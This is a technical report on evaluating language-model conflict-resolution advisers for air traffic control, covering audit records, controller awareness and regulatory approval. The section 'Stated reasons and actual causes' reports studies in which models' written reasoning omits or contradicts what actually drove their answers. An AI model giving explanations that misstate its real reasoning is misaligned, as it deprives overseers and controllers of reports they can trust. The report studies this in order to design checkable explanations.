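Investigators also have to line up recordings from different systems. British air traffic control units must time-stamp voice recordings to within two seconds of universal time, according to a CAA consultation. That is accurate enough to match a radio call with a radar track, since an airliner at 480 kt covers about a quarter of a mile in two seconds. But it is too coarse to put a language-model agent's steps in order, because the fastest model tested by Ghazanfari and colleagues could finish seven short replies in that time. The tool should therefore number its steps as well.

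### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Storing only the input and rerunning the program when something goes wrong usually works for ordinary software, but it may not reproduce a language model's advice. The model normally picks its tokens at random, so a rerun needs at least the same random seed, and many companies that host models don't guarantee the same output even then.

Even at temperature zero, rounding differences can change the answer. A hosted model processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked an open Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and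 got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

Small differences between runs add up over a long answer. If two runs that have matched so far have a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each next token, they will produce the same 200-token reply 82 per cent of the time, but the same 3,000 tokens of reasoning only 5 per cent of the time.

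A version change can make a rerun impossible. The hosting company may point the same product name at a newer model or withdraw the old one, leaving the air traffic provider unable to run the software that gave the advice. The old record is still valid evidence of what happened, but answers from the new version don't explain why the old one gave that advice. Success rates measured on the old version don't automatically apply to the new one either. An air traffic provider that runs an open model can keep a copy. Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the provider also has to keep the surrounding software.

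Reruns are still useful for estimating how often a fault occurs. If a stored model proposes heading 010 in three of 100 reruns of the crossing, the error was not a one-off. The separation checker, by contrast, should return exactly the same result every time it runs on the same stored input.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

When a model writes "turn B left because A is crossing ahead," the reason fits the advice but may not describe the calculation that led to it. The model generates both the advice and the reason as text, and nothing forces the reason to match that calculation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

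In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In an air traffic tool, an old recommendation still in the input could similarly change the advice without being mentioned in the explanation.

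Another test from 2025 gave better results for the stronger models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then asked the same questions with the order reversed. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The team classed 13 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's question pairs as unfaithful in this way, compared with 0.04 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's when it reasoned at length first. This method detects only reasons that contradict each other, so it would miss a false reason that a model gives consistently.

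Both studies used general questions and models that have since been replaced. A model's written steps may also reflect its reasoning more faithfully in a long calculation that it can't do without them. But the 2026 study by Darrell and colleagues found a mismatch in air traffic text too, when Mistral 7B described a danger correctly and then reported a milder category than its description supported.

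Investigators can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the model said it advised a left turn because of a storm to the east, they can run it 50 times on the stored input and 50 times with the storm deleted. If it advises the left turn in 46 runs with the storm and 45 without, the storm probably had little influence. A controller has no time for such a test and needs an explanation that is useful even if it doesn't give the actual cause of the advice.

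### Two explanations for one turn

Suppose the tool advises turning B left onto heading 350, and its display could give either of these reasons:

- "Conflict with A: 4.2 NM in 5.4 minutes. After the turn: 9.0 NM. Other traffic within 20 NM: none."
- "A left turn is the safest and most efficient option in the present traffic and follows good controlling practice."

The controller can check the first explanation against the traffic picture. A is where the text implies, the extended tracks show the two aircraft converging, and a left turn points B behind A. If aircraft C is flying 7 NM west of B, the controller can see that "Other traffic within 20 NM: none" is false and reject the turn before it causes a conflict with C.

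The second reason makes no claim that a controller could check against the display. It would sound just as plausible with "right" in place of "left", even though the right turn onto heading 010 leaves only 0.6 NM. If the first reason were rewritten for the right turn, it would have to include that figure, provided ordinary software fills in the numbers from the checked record.

Even correct numbers don't show why the model chose this turn. It may have copied a left turn from a library of past conflicts. This hardly matters for the controller's decision, because the 9.0 NM is correct either way, but it matters to the provider, because copying can fail in the next conflict, as it did for Andriuškevičius and Sun's agents.

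The first reason the controller sees is under 20 words long and takes about five seconds to read. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that EASA's definition of explainability includes "appropriate timing". *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations are not always necessary, so longer ones can stay hidden until the controller asks for them.

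### Showing the relevant aircraft

Controllers have tried similar explanations with two agents from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Hawk follows rules and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient plans; neither is a language model. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which controllers thought aloud while they watched each agent run a simulated sector. The display listed recent clearances and circled the aircraft that limited the agent's choices for a selected flight. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths.

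The circles exposed a mistake in Hawk's reasoning. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching it up at 12 kt, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". At that rate, a gap of 10 NM takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5 NM. In another case, the controllers could not understand from the display why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

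Falcon was harder to follow. To plan for an aircraft entering the sector, it finds the traffic relevant to that aircraft and the traffic relevant to that traffic, then optimises all their paths together. One controller appreciated seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues conclude that complex agents need displays better matched to them, and refer to a companion paper on Falcon's planning method, *Towards Transparent AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Mohamed, Carvell and others.

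These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues report comments instead of error counts or response times. The findings do show that controllers can use a list of relevant aircraft to diagnose an agent's error. With a language model, separate software would have to compute the list. That list would show which traffic limits the turn, but not which traffic influenced the model.

### Mallard's audit trail

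Project Bluebird's planning program Mallard, presented in January 2026, records its reasons as a by-product of how it plans. It works in airspace where aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 NM to either side. Mallard chooses among lanes, levels and speeds, so it would never propose a heading such as 350.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes plans made of small units, each with a trigger, an action and a completion condition. One unit might be "when A has passed, climb to flight level 350, complete on reaching 350". Several units form a manoeuvre, manoeuvres form a flight plan, and all the flight plans form the sector plan.

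Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour of traffic. It sorts each conflict into one of 36 classes, according to whether the aircraft are climbing, level or descending, how their headings relate, and which is faster. Each class has a ranked list of strategies from expert controllers. Mallard finds the parts of the plans that cause the conflict and replaces only those. If the next simulation shows a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too. It can go up to three changes deep before it undoes a change and tries the next strategy. It cannot reverse a change, such as a descent, until the conflict that prompted it has passed.

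For the crossing example, the trail might record that two level aircraft were on crossing paths at similar speeds, that "maintain flight level 350" in B's plan caused the conflict, and that a descent to 340 was the first strategy that passed. Because these entries are the program's actual steps, the explanation can't differ from how the decision was made, as a language model's can.

Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds, so the trail doesn't show that the descent was better than a climb. Mallard tried a descent first because of the experts' ranking. It also samples variations in wind and aircraft performance, so an exact replay would need those samples or their random seeds. With five strategies to try at each of three depths, a difficult conflict could produce 155 candidate plans, too many to read during the encounter.

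The designers therefore propose two displays. One would show working controllers the planned paths, clearances ready to issue and conflict alerts with suggested resolutions. The other would let instructors and trainees replay the whole history afterwards. The team has built prototypes but has not yet had controllers test how well they work.

There is also little evidence of how well Mallard performs. British controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios said its logic broadly matched their own. In early tests on a few training scenarios, it resolved conflicts without creating new ones, but the paper reporting these tests gives no success rate or computing time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues say they plan to assess Mallard once it is mature.

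A language-model agent can log its text and tool calls, but it can't log in readable form how the model calculated the next token from them. A developer can reduce this problem by limiting the model's role. In DLR's ALI, a solver produces the list of solutions, so ordinary logs can explain how each one got onto the list. Only the model's filtering and sorting of the list lack a comparable record.

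### Answers linked to accident records

Another approach links a model's answer to the records behind it. Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in the Skies*, turned American accident data from 1990 to November 2025 into a knowledge graph, a database that stores entities and the relationships between them. The graph has 205,922 entities and 137,241 relationships, which connect accidents to aircraft and aircraft to manufacturers. Llama 3 translates a user's question into a database query, and the screen shows the answer beside the query and the records it returned.

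One published example shows why it helps to see the query. A user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The query filtered for both conditions and returned two records, but their visible columns gave neither the manufacturer nor a usable location. The model's response was that it was unclear whether the accidents matched the request. A reader who can see the query can tell that they did, if the database is right. The links identify the records behind the answer but don't guarantee that the answer interprets them correctly.

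Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that a valid query can still miss part of the question. Their system also does not yet automatically merge two names for the same thing, so a search may miss records. They claim it is more accurate than a language model alone but publish no accuracy figures.

The graph contains past accidents, not the live state of a sector. A controller could use a similar system to trace "the minimum here is 5 NM" to a rule and its edition. But whether aircraft B should turn left now depends on current positions and the separation check, so a controller can't confirm that advice from accident records.

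### A requirement for records and explanations

The tool must store the items in the table at the start of this section for every piece of advice, every rejected proposal and every declaration of no advice. Times must be within two seconds of universal time, and the steps must be numbered in sequence. The provider must keep the record for at least 30 days, or until any investigation ends, and must be able to read it without running the language model. Each explanation shown with a resolution must name the conflicting aircraft and give the predicted distance before and after the manoeuvre, in 25 words or fewer. Software must take these values from the checked record, and the tool must not display a reason it cannot check.

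An evaluator can pick 100 pieces of advice at random from a day of simulated traffic, switch the language model off, and ask an investigator to reconstruct each event from the record alone. The reconstruction must match a separate screen recording, and the checker must reach its original decision again from the stored input. The evaluator then replaces the advised heading with a wrong one, adds an aircraft, or removes one of those involved. The explanation must change accordingly or disappear along with the advice, and the tool fails if it gives the same reason for a left turn as for a right turn.

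The two-second tolerance comes from British rules for voice recordings, and the 30-day period matches the older British order and the Dutch proposal. Applying either to a language model's inputs and outputs is an inference, as is the word limit. The experiments on hints support barring reasons that software cannot check, though they did not involve air traffic. Procter and colleagues' sessions give early support for naming the relevant aircraft.

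## Keeping the controller aware and in charge

A separation check can't stop wrong advice that comes from missing data. If a controller clears aircraft A to flight level 360 by voice and the tool never receives that clearance, the tool may propose the same level for aircraft B. Only the controller can then keep B from being sent there, by remembering the call to A and connecting it with the proposal.

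### What the controller has to know

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided into three levels. At the first level, the controller notices that aircraft A and B are both at flight level 350. At the second, the controller understands that their paths cross. At the third, the controller expects them to pass about four miles apart in five minutes unless somebody acts.

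A controller who uses an advisory tool also has to keep track of it. To judge the climb for B, the controller must know whether the tool is still working, whether it has received A's new clearance, and exactly what it proposes.

A collision over the German town of Überlingen shows the danger of not knowing whether a tool is working. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at flight level 360 on crossing courses, under Zurich's control, when they collided, killing all 71 people on board. According to the 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the controller was working two desks alone while his colleague rested, and a late arrival at another airport took up much of his attention. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, and he did not know that this had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen.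 The main telephone system was down and the backup line was faulty, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the conflict on their own equipment, couldn't reach him.

The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began that instruction, the onboard collision avoidance systems commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

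The missing alert looked the same to the controller as a sky without conflicts. An advice window that froze without warning could mislead a controller in the same way, and would be more likely to mislead one who had come to depend on it.

A tool that stops advising when a pilot reports a TCAS command would have stopped too late at Überlingen, because the controller gave his instruction before TCAS commanded the opposite. A tool should therefore not propose a change of level in the last minute before a possible collision, since TCAS may be about to command the opposite one.

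### How reliable advice weakens awareness

People pay less attention to a task when a machine usually does it well. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes how operators may then miss a failure because they have stopped looking at the raw information. If they do notice it, they may not understand the situation, because people remember their own actions better than a machine's. Their manual skills may also have faded. For example, a controller who has accepted the tool's headings for a year has had less practice at working one out within four minutes.

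The lumberjack in the title refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. Similarly, automation that takes over more of a decision helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong. Wickens cites a meta-analysis that supports both effects. It also found that situation awareness was lower with more automation, but this effect was weak, and the correlation doesn't prove that lost awareness caused the failures.

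In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict decision aid in simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which crews choose their own routes. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and lowered their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. An aid that misses a conflict can therefore be worse than no aid, because the controller is no longer searching as carefully.

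General Aviation News (2009) reported a similar result from a larger group, who were not necessarily controllers. The researcher, Sethumadhavan, trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions.

These two experiments concern missed conflicts, whereas a Singapore experiment described by Wickens tested a harmful recommendation. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience first worked several blocks of traffic with a resolution aid that was always right. The aid then recommended a manoeuvre that would send the aircraft into conflict with a third, the same kind of error as turning B towards C in the crossing example. Participants resolved a smaller share of conflicts at this first failure.

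Half the participants had an extra display that showed the traffic from the side, with altitude on the vertical axis. An ordinary radar screen shows altitude only as a number beside each aircraft, so a climb into another aircraft's path is hard to see. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the awareness this display supported offset the loss at the first failure by 30 per cent. The side view also helped participants answer questions such as how high one flight was relative to another.

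In the same experiment, the resolution aid improved performance by 13.7 per cent and cut workload by 46.4 per cent compared with manual work. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* that even imperfect advice helped in both light and heavy traffic, provided its reliability stayed above a threshold. For tools that only detect conflicts, Wickens puts the threshold at about 75 per cent.

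No air traffic provider would accept a tool that was wrong a quarter of the time, so that threshold is useful mainly as a warning that an aid can raise a controller's average performance and still make the rare failure worse. Participants in Singapore received the wrong advice after a few blocks of traffic, but in a control centre it might come after months of good advice, when the controller would expect it even less.

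### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers often reject automation because it solves conflicts differently than they would. One remedy is to match its advice to the controller's own way of working, which researchers call strategic conformance.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested this idea with sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland. They first solved a series of conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they worked the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the points renamed so that they wouldn't recognise them. This time they received solutions that supposedly came from an automated adviser. In fact, half were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently.

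Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. But they disagreed with their own solutions in 25 per cent of cases.

The controllers may have changed their minds. Westin analysed controllers' repeated solutions to the same conflict and found that they were consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but inconsistent about whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A program that copies a controller's usual heading to the degree may therefore be copying a choice that varies from day to day.

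There is little evidence for another possible explanation, distrust of machines. In a follow-up, five controllers slightly preferred advice presented as coming from a person when they answered questionnaires, but showed no such preference in the simulator. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* reports an experiment that did not confirm the main result. Its nine trainees accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

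The European MAHALO project used machine learning and a larger group of controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 32 of the 34 controllers they recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine tasks and proposed a heading for each conflict.

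The advice came from a model of that controller's preferences, a model of the group's preferences, or a program that optimised separation and flight path without regard to either. The team also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also added a sentence giving the reason and the intended miss distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations of source and display twice.

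The source of the advice affected whether controllers accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how they resolved the conflict. Miss distance mattered especially for the optimised advice, which controllers liked better when it left a distance close to the one they preferred. In the crossing example, a controller who likes to leave 9 NM might dislike a slowdown that leaves 5.5 NM, even though both distances are legal. The paper's abstract reports no comparable effect of the explanations.

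Thirty-six conflicts were too few to train a stable model of one person, so the team built each personal model from patterns in that controller's repeated solutions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how controllers respond to personalized advice than of whether a machine can learn to give it.

Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, trained models to imitate controllers. Eight controllers resolved conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector. They differed mainly in the direction and size of their turns, and their choices depended on how close the conflict was to the sector boundary. The models learned the whole manoeuvre, including which aircraft to move. With some noise added to the data, they still picked the same aircraft as the controller more than 92.7 per cent of the time, and their average heading error was below 5.3 degrees.

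A heading error of that size can remove much of the separation margin. If the controller would turn B ten degrees left and the model proposes only five, the aircraft are still legally separated, but they pass 6.9 NM apart instead of 9.5.

Guleria then asked controllers to choose between solutions, and in over 70 per cent of scenarios they picked those that matched their own strategy. Guleria treats this as evidence that controllers are more likely to accept matching advice, though their acceptance is useful only if the advice is right.

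The replay experiment and MAHALO did not test what happens when matching advice is wrong. The colleague's solutions in the replay experiment were all workable, and none of MAHALO's seven measures covered situation awareness or detection of planted errors. Westin warns that a personalised system can influence trust regardless of how reliable the system is. If controllers accept advice faster when it looks familiar, they may do so even when it is wrong.

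One of the better arguments for using language models is that they could follow a controller's stated wishes, but the same ability could make the controller less vigilant. If a controller tells a model to "leave the heavy one level" and its answer reflects that instruction, the model may seem to share the controller's understanding of the traffic even when it has missed another aircraft.

The published experiments don't show how large this risk is. The three BlueSky studies of conflict resolution involved no controllers, so none measured controllers' awareness or whether they would notice wrong advice. Xue and colleagues note that simulations with people are slow and expensive, especially with aviation experts, and propose language-model agents as stand-ins for controllers. Such agents may help to debug a tool, but they can't show how a person's attention changes after a month of good advice.

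### When a human decision is a real safeguard

Leaving the decision to a controller protects against an advisory tool's errors only as far as the controller is likely to catch them. Suppliers and managers often say that such a tool is safe because a human makes the decision. They are partly right, since a controller can look at the radar, remember a radio call the software missed, and decline a bad proposal.

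Let q be the share of advice that is wrong and c the share of wrong advice that controllers catch. The share of all advice that turns into a wrong clearance is then

q(1 − c)

A provider can't judge safety from the tool's accuracy alone, because controllers may catch fewer errors as they come to trust the tool. As a hypothetical example, suppose one piece of advice in 100 is wrong and controllers catch 90 per cent of the errors. One piece in 1,000 then leads to a wrong clearance. If the developer improves the tool until only one piece in 500 is wrong, but controllers then catch only 40 per cent of the errors, 1.2 pieces in 1,000 lead to a wrong clearance (0.002 × 0.6). Slightly more wrong clearances reach pilots, even though the tool makes a fifth as many errors.

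A controller can veto the tool's advice in practice only if there is time to find something better. In the crossing example, the controller must call B's left turn by 4.1 minutes. If the tool shows its advice at 3.8 minutes, the controller has 18 seconds. Reading the advice takes about five seconds, and the rest might be enough to notice a mistake, but not to work out another resolution and check it against other traffic. The controller can then only choose between a doubtful manoeuvre and a probable loss of separation. The tool must leave two minutes for a controller who receives no advice, and a controller who receives bad advice needs the same two minutes.

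The controller also needs information that doesn't come from the tool. A summary written from the same incomplete data will confirm the climb for B, but the radar display and the controller's memory of the call to A may contradict it, so the tool must not replace or cover the ordinary traffic display.

Workload sets a third limit. If a busy sector produces 20 pieces of advice an hour and the controller takes 40 seconds to check each, checking takes about 13 minutes of every hour. A controller who doesn't have that time will start to approve advice without reading it, and will be most tempted to when traffic is heaviest.

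The procedure can also weaken a veto. In MAHALO's Italian sessions, controllers could adjust the proposed heading, reverse the turn or change the level, but they had no button to reject the advice and couldn't move the other aircraft. The team added a reject option for the Swedish sessions. In half of the replay experiment's runs, the proposal took effect unless the controller vetoed it within 15 seconds, so a distracted controller could accept it by default. Westin didn't compare consent with veto in the statistical analysis, so the experiment doesn't show how much the difference mattered.

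Voice radio gives some protection here, because the controller has to say the new heading aloud and hear the pilot repeat it. A system that sends clearances as data messages, as MAHALO's simulator did, can reduce this to a click. Designers should be careful about removing a step that makes people think about the heading.

The case for advice is much stronger when a centre is short-staffed. The controller at Überlingen had nobody beside him to notice the conflict, and even a simple reminder two minutes earlier could have given him time to act. If a resolution aid can nearly halve workload, as in the Singapore experiment, refusing it also makes control less safe. When only one controller is available on a given night, the relevant comparison is with that controller working unaided, not with a rested pair.

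But a provider could use the same tool to justify having that controller work alone, as in the single-controller sectors that inspired DLR's prototype. The tool's advice can improve safety by supporting an overworked controller, but using it to replace a second controller removes someone who checks the first controller's work and could catch the tool's errors, such as a missed call. A trial should therefore test the tool with the number of staff the provider intends to use.

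### When to speak, and what to show

A tool can reduce over-reliance by showing the conflict before it proposes a solution. In the crossing example, it could highlight A and B as soon as it detects the conflict, and show the left turn only when the controller asks for it or when the two-minute limit approaches. The controller would then usually have looked at the traffic and perhaps formed a plan before seeing the tool's.

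An experiment from another field gives this idea some support. Wickens reports on volunteers who moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct trials, the system received wrong coordinates and guided the arm towards a table. Volunteers using the autopilot performed best in normal use and worst when it failed. The guidance line helped less in normal use but did hardly any harm when it failed. Highlighting a conflict is more like the guidance line than the autopilot, though controllers have to watch many aircraft and the volunteers moved only one arm.

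The tool should show geometry as a picture. If it draws a line from B on heading 350, the controller can see at once that the line runs towards C, whereas reading a sentence means looking away from the traffic. Text is more useful for facts that are hard to draw, such as "A's clearance unconfirmed". Spoken answers would compete with the pilots on the radio, so they are a poor choice for a tactical desk.

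However, a display's design affects how controllers resolve conflicts. Westin found that trainees who used a more detailed conflict diagram understood it better and solved more conflicts by changing speed, because they saw options that the simpler diagram hid. Westin suggests that such displays, which show what is possible and leave the choice to the controller, could accompany direct advice and allow for differences between controllers.

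It is harder to decide whether to offer one resolution or several. Wickens classes a list of options as less automated than a single command, which suggests that controllers would stay more involved with a list. But each option takes time to read and check, and three options from the same data can share the same mistake. If C is missing from the tool's data, offering left turns of ten and fifteen degrees doesn't give the controller a real choice. A reasonable compromise is to show one resolution with its numbers and keep a second, of a different kind, one click away. If the first is a turn, the second could be a climb, which would at least fail for different reasons.

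The tool should also show what it left out, such as "turns for A not tested" or "no data on the western military area", so the controller knows where to look. It should mention only gaps that affect the conflict on the screen, because people stop reading long lists of standard warnings that never change.

Pham and colleagues argue that controllers also need meaningful work to stay engaged. A provider could switch the tool off for part of each week so that controllers keep finding and resolving conflicts themselves. The provider would have to schedule this for quiet periods, which give less practice in the situations where controllers would need the skill most.

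### A requirement for awareness and control

After a long run of correct advice, at least nine in ten controllers must reject the first piece of wrong advice before they issue the clearance. Controllers using the tool must find the conflicts it misses, and answer questions about the traffic, at least as well as they do without it. If the tool stops working, they must notice within ten seconds and keep all aircraft separated. They must be able to reject or change any proposal, and the tool must never treat a lack of response as approval.

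An evaluator can test this in a human-in-the-loop simulation with 30 licensed controllers, at the staffing level planned for operations. After several sessions of correct advice, the tool gives wrong advice that its own checker would pass. It might advise a climb for B to flight level 360 just after the controller has cleared A to that level by voice, or a turn for B towards an aircraft that is on the radar display but missing from the tool's data. The test needs many controllers because each can meet a first error only once. If all 30 catch the error, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that more than nine in ten controllers would.

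In later sessions, the evaluator makes the tool miss a conflict and then freezes the tool. The evaluator also pauses the traffic without warning, blanks the screen, and asks where particular aircraft are and which will come close to each other. The evaluator repeats the planted errors with advice in each controller's own style. The evaluator also counts how often controllers reject correct advice, because a controller who rejects all advice would otherwise pass.

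The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Metzger and Parasuraman's results support testing for missed conflicts, and the Singapore experiment supports measuring the first failure separately. Both studies used conventional automation in simulators, so applying their results to language models is an inference. The nine-in-ten share and the ten-second limit are also inferences.

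## How much evidence approval would take

Before an air traffic provider can use an advisory tool, it has to show its national aviation authority that the sector will remain safe. Passing the tests described so far isn't enough to show this. The evidence the provider needs depends on how severe a failure could be and how often it could tolerate one.

### Approving a change

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/373 covers any change to a provider's "functional system", meaning its equipment, procedures and people. Slides from a workshop held by CANSO, the providers' trade association, and EUROCONTROL (2019) quote the rule. The provider must notify the authority of a planned change, supply more information on request, and inform other providers that the change affects. The authority then decides whether to review the provider's argument, based on how serious the consequences could be and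 whether the argument is complex or unfamiliar. It would therefore almost certainly review an argument for a language model.

The argument starts with a hazard analysis, in which the provider lists the ways the tool could fail, works out the worst credible effect of each, and ranks these effects by severity class. Under the current regulation, the provider chooses the classification scheme. An older European scheme had five classes, from an accident (class 1) to no immediate effect on safety (class 5). The classes in between depended on whether aircraft came within half the separation minimum and whether anyone still had control of the situation.

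If the tool misses the conflict in the crossing example and nobody notices, A and B pass 4.2 NM apart, which is a class 3 hazard. If the controller accepts the suggested right turn, they pass 1.1 NM apart, less than half the minimum separation, which is class 2. If the tool shows that it has no advice, it only adds to the controller's work, which is class 4. A repealed EU rule, *Review procedure of the proposed changes*, required the authority to review every change with a class 1 or class 2 hazard.

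Next, the provider sets safety targets. Under Regulation 2017/373, these must keep the system as safe as it was before the change, or the provider must justify the difference. Suppose a centre has 20 sectors and the tool shows 20 pieces of advice an hour in each, 16 hours a day, or about 2.3 million pieces a year. The provider decides that wrong advice may cause at most one loss of separation in five years, and argues that the tool will prevent more than that. If controllers catch nine out of ten pieces of wrong advice, and each one they miss causes a loss of separation, the tool may show two wrong pieces a year, or about one in a million.

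Targets for accidents are much stricter. ESARR 4, an older Eurocontrol requirement, allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to no more than one accident in about 65 million flight hours. No trial could check that rate directly, so engineers use it to set limits on failures they can test.

The provider also needs evidence about the software. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) added an accepted method based on an earlier EU regulation on software. Engineers trace each safety requirement through the design to a test, and confirm that they install the version they tested. In a conventional conflict detector, they can trace "warn below 5 NM" to particular lines of code. No part of a language model corresponds to "never turn B towards C", so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the model's behaviour.

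All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The provider must also specify what it will monitor once the system is in use to show that it still meets the targets. For an advisory tool, this could include how often the separate checker rejects the model's proposals.

### Rules written for other kinds of AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Most guidance so far is for learned AI. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning assumes that developers freeze the model before approval. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International, also covers models trained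 in advance.

Even when a language model's parameters are fixed, its answers depend on the prompt, the conversation and any documents the software retrieves. If Andriuškevičius and Sun's agent kept adding conflicts to its library in service, its advice could change even if the model didn't. The provider would therefore have to control the library and the prompt as strictly as the model.

Training data is a bigger obstacle. European guidance calls for evidence that the data represents the conditions in which the system will work. A provider that buys a general-purpose model can't easily supply that evidence, because another company trained the model on a vast collection of text, most of it unrelated to air traffic.

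NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, was EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. A second proposal is to set rules for particular areas of aviation, and EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 among the laws concerned.

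EASA (2026) put Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper out for comment until 12 August 2026, with new guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little human involvement. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters, reports that the draft includes large language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones only under strict limits on how critical their task is. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

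The EU AI Act applies to aviation mainly through EASA's rules. Article 108 of the Act requires future aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but none of these duties requires testing whether a model can keep aircraft apart. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

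| Document | Status in late 2026 | General-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | in force | no specific provisions |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, not binding | not covered |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft guidance | included, with limits |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposal | left for later |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft | not covered |
| FAA roadmap | plan for future work | no approval method |
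| EU AI Act | in force, with later dates for some duties | duties for their makers, none specific to aviation |

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026 for the joint standard, but EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a companion report, planned for mid-2027, on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning.

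None of the binding rules in the table sets out how to approve a general-purpose language model. A provider could still make its case under Regulation 2017/373, but the authority would have little precedent to go on. Carvell and colleagues know of no system in operation that automates controllers' decisions. They consider the closest to be Eurocontrol's ARGOS, a prototype built on hand-written rules of thumb.

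### What a test count proves

In Andriuškevičius and Sun's best configuration, one scenario in 120 failed, an observed failure rate of 0.8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the agent may have been lucky. To find the highest rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance of seeing at most one failure to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹ = 0.05

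The solution is p = 3.9 per cent, or about one conflict in 26.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At that confidence level, 3,000 runs without a failure show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs, and more if any of them fail.

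| Failures seen | Runs needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
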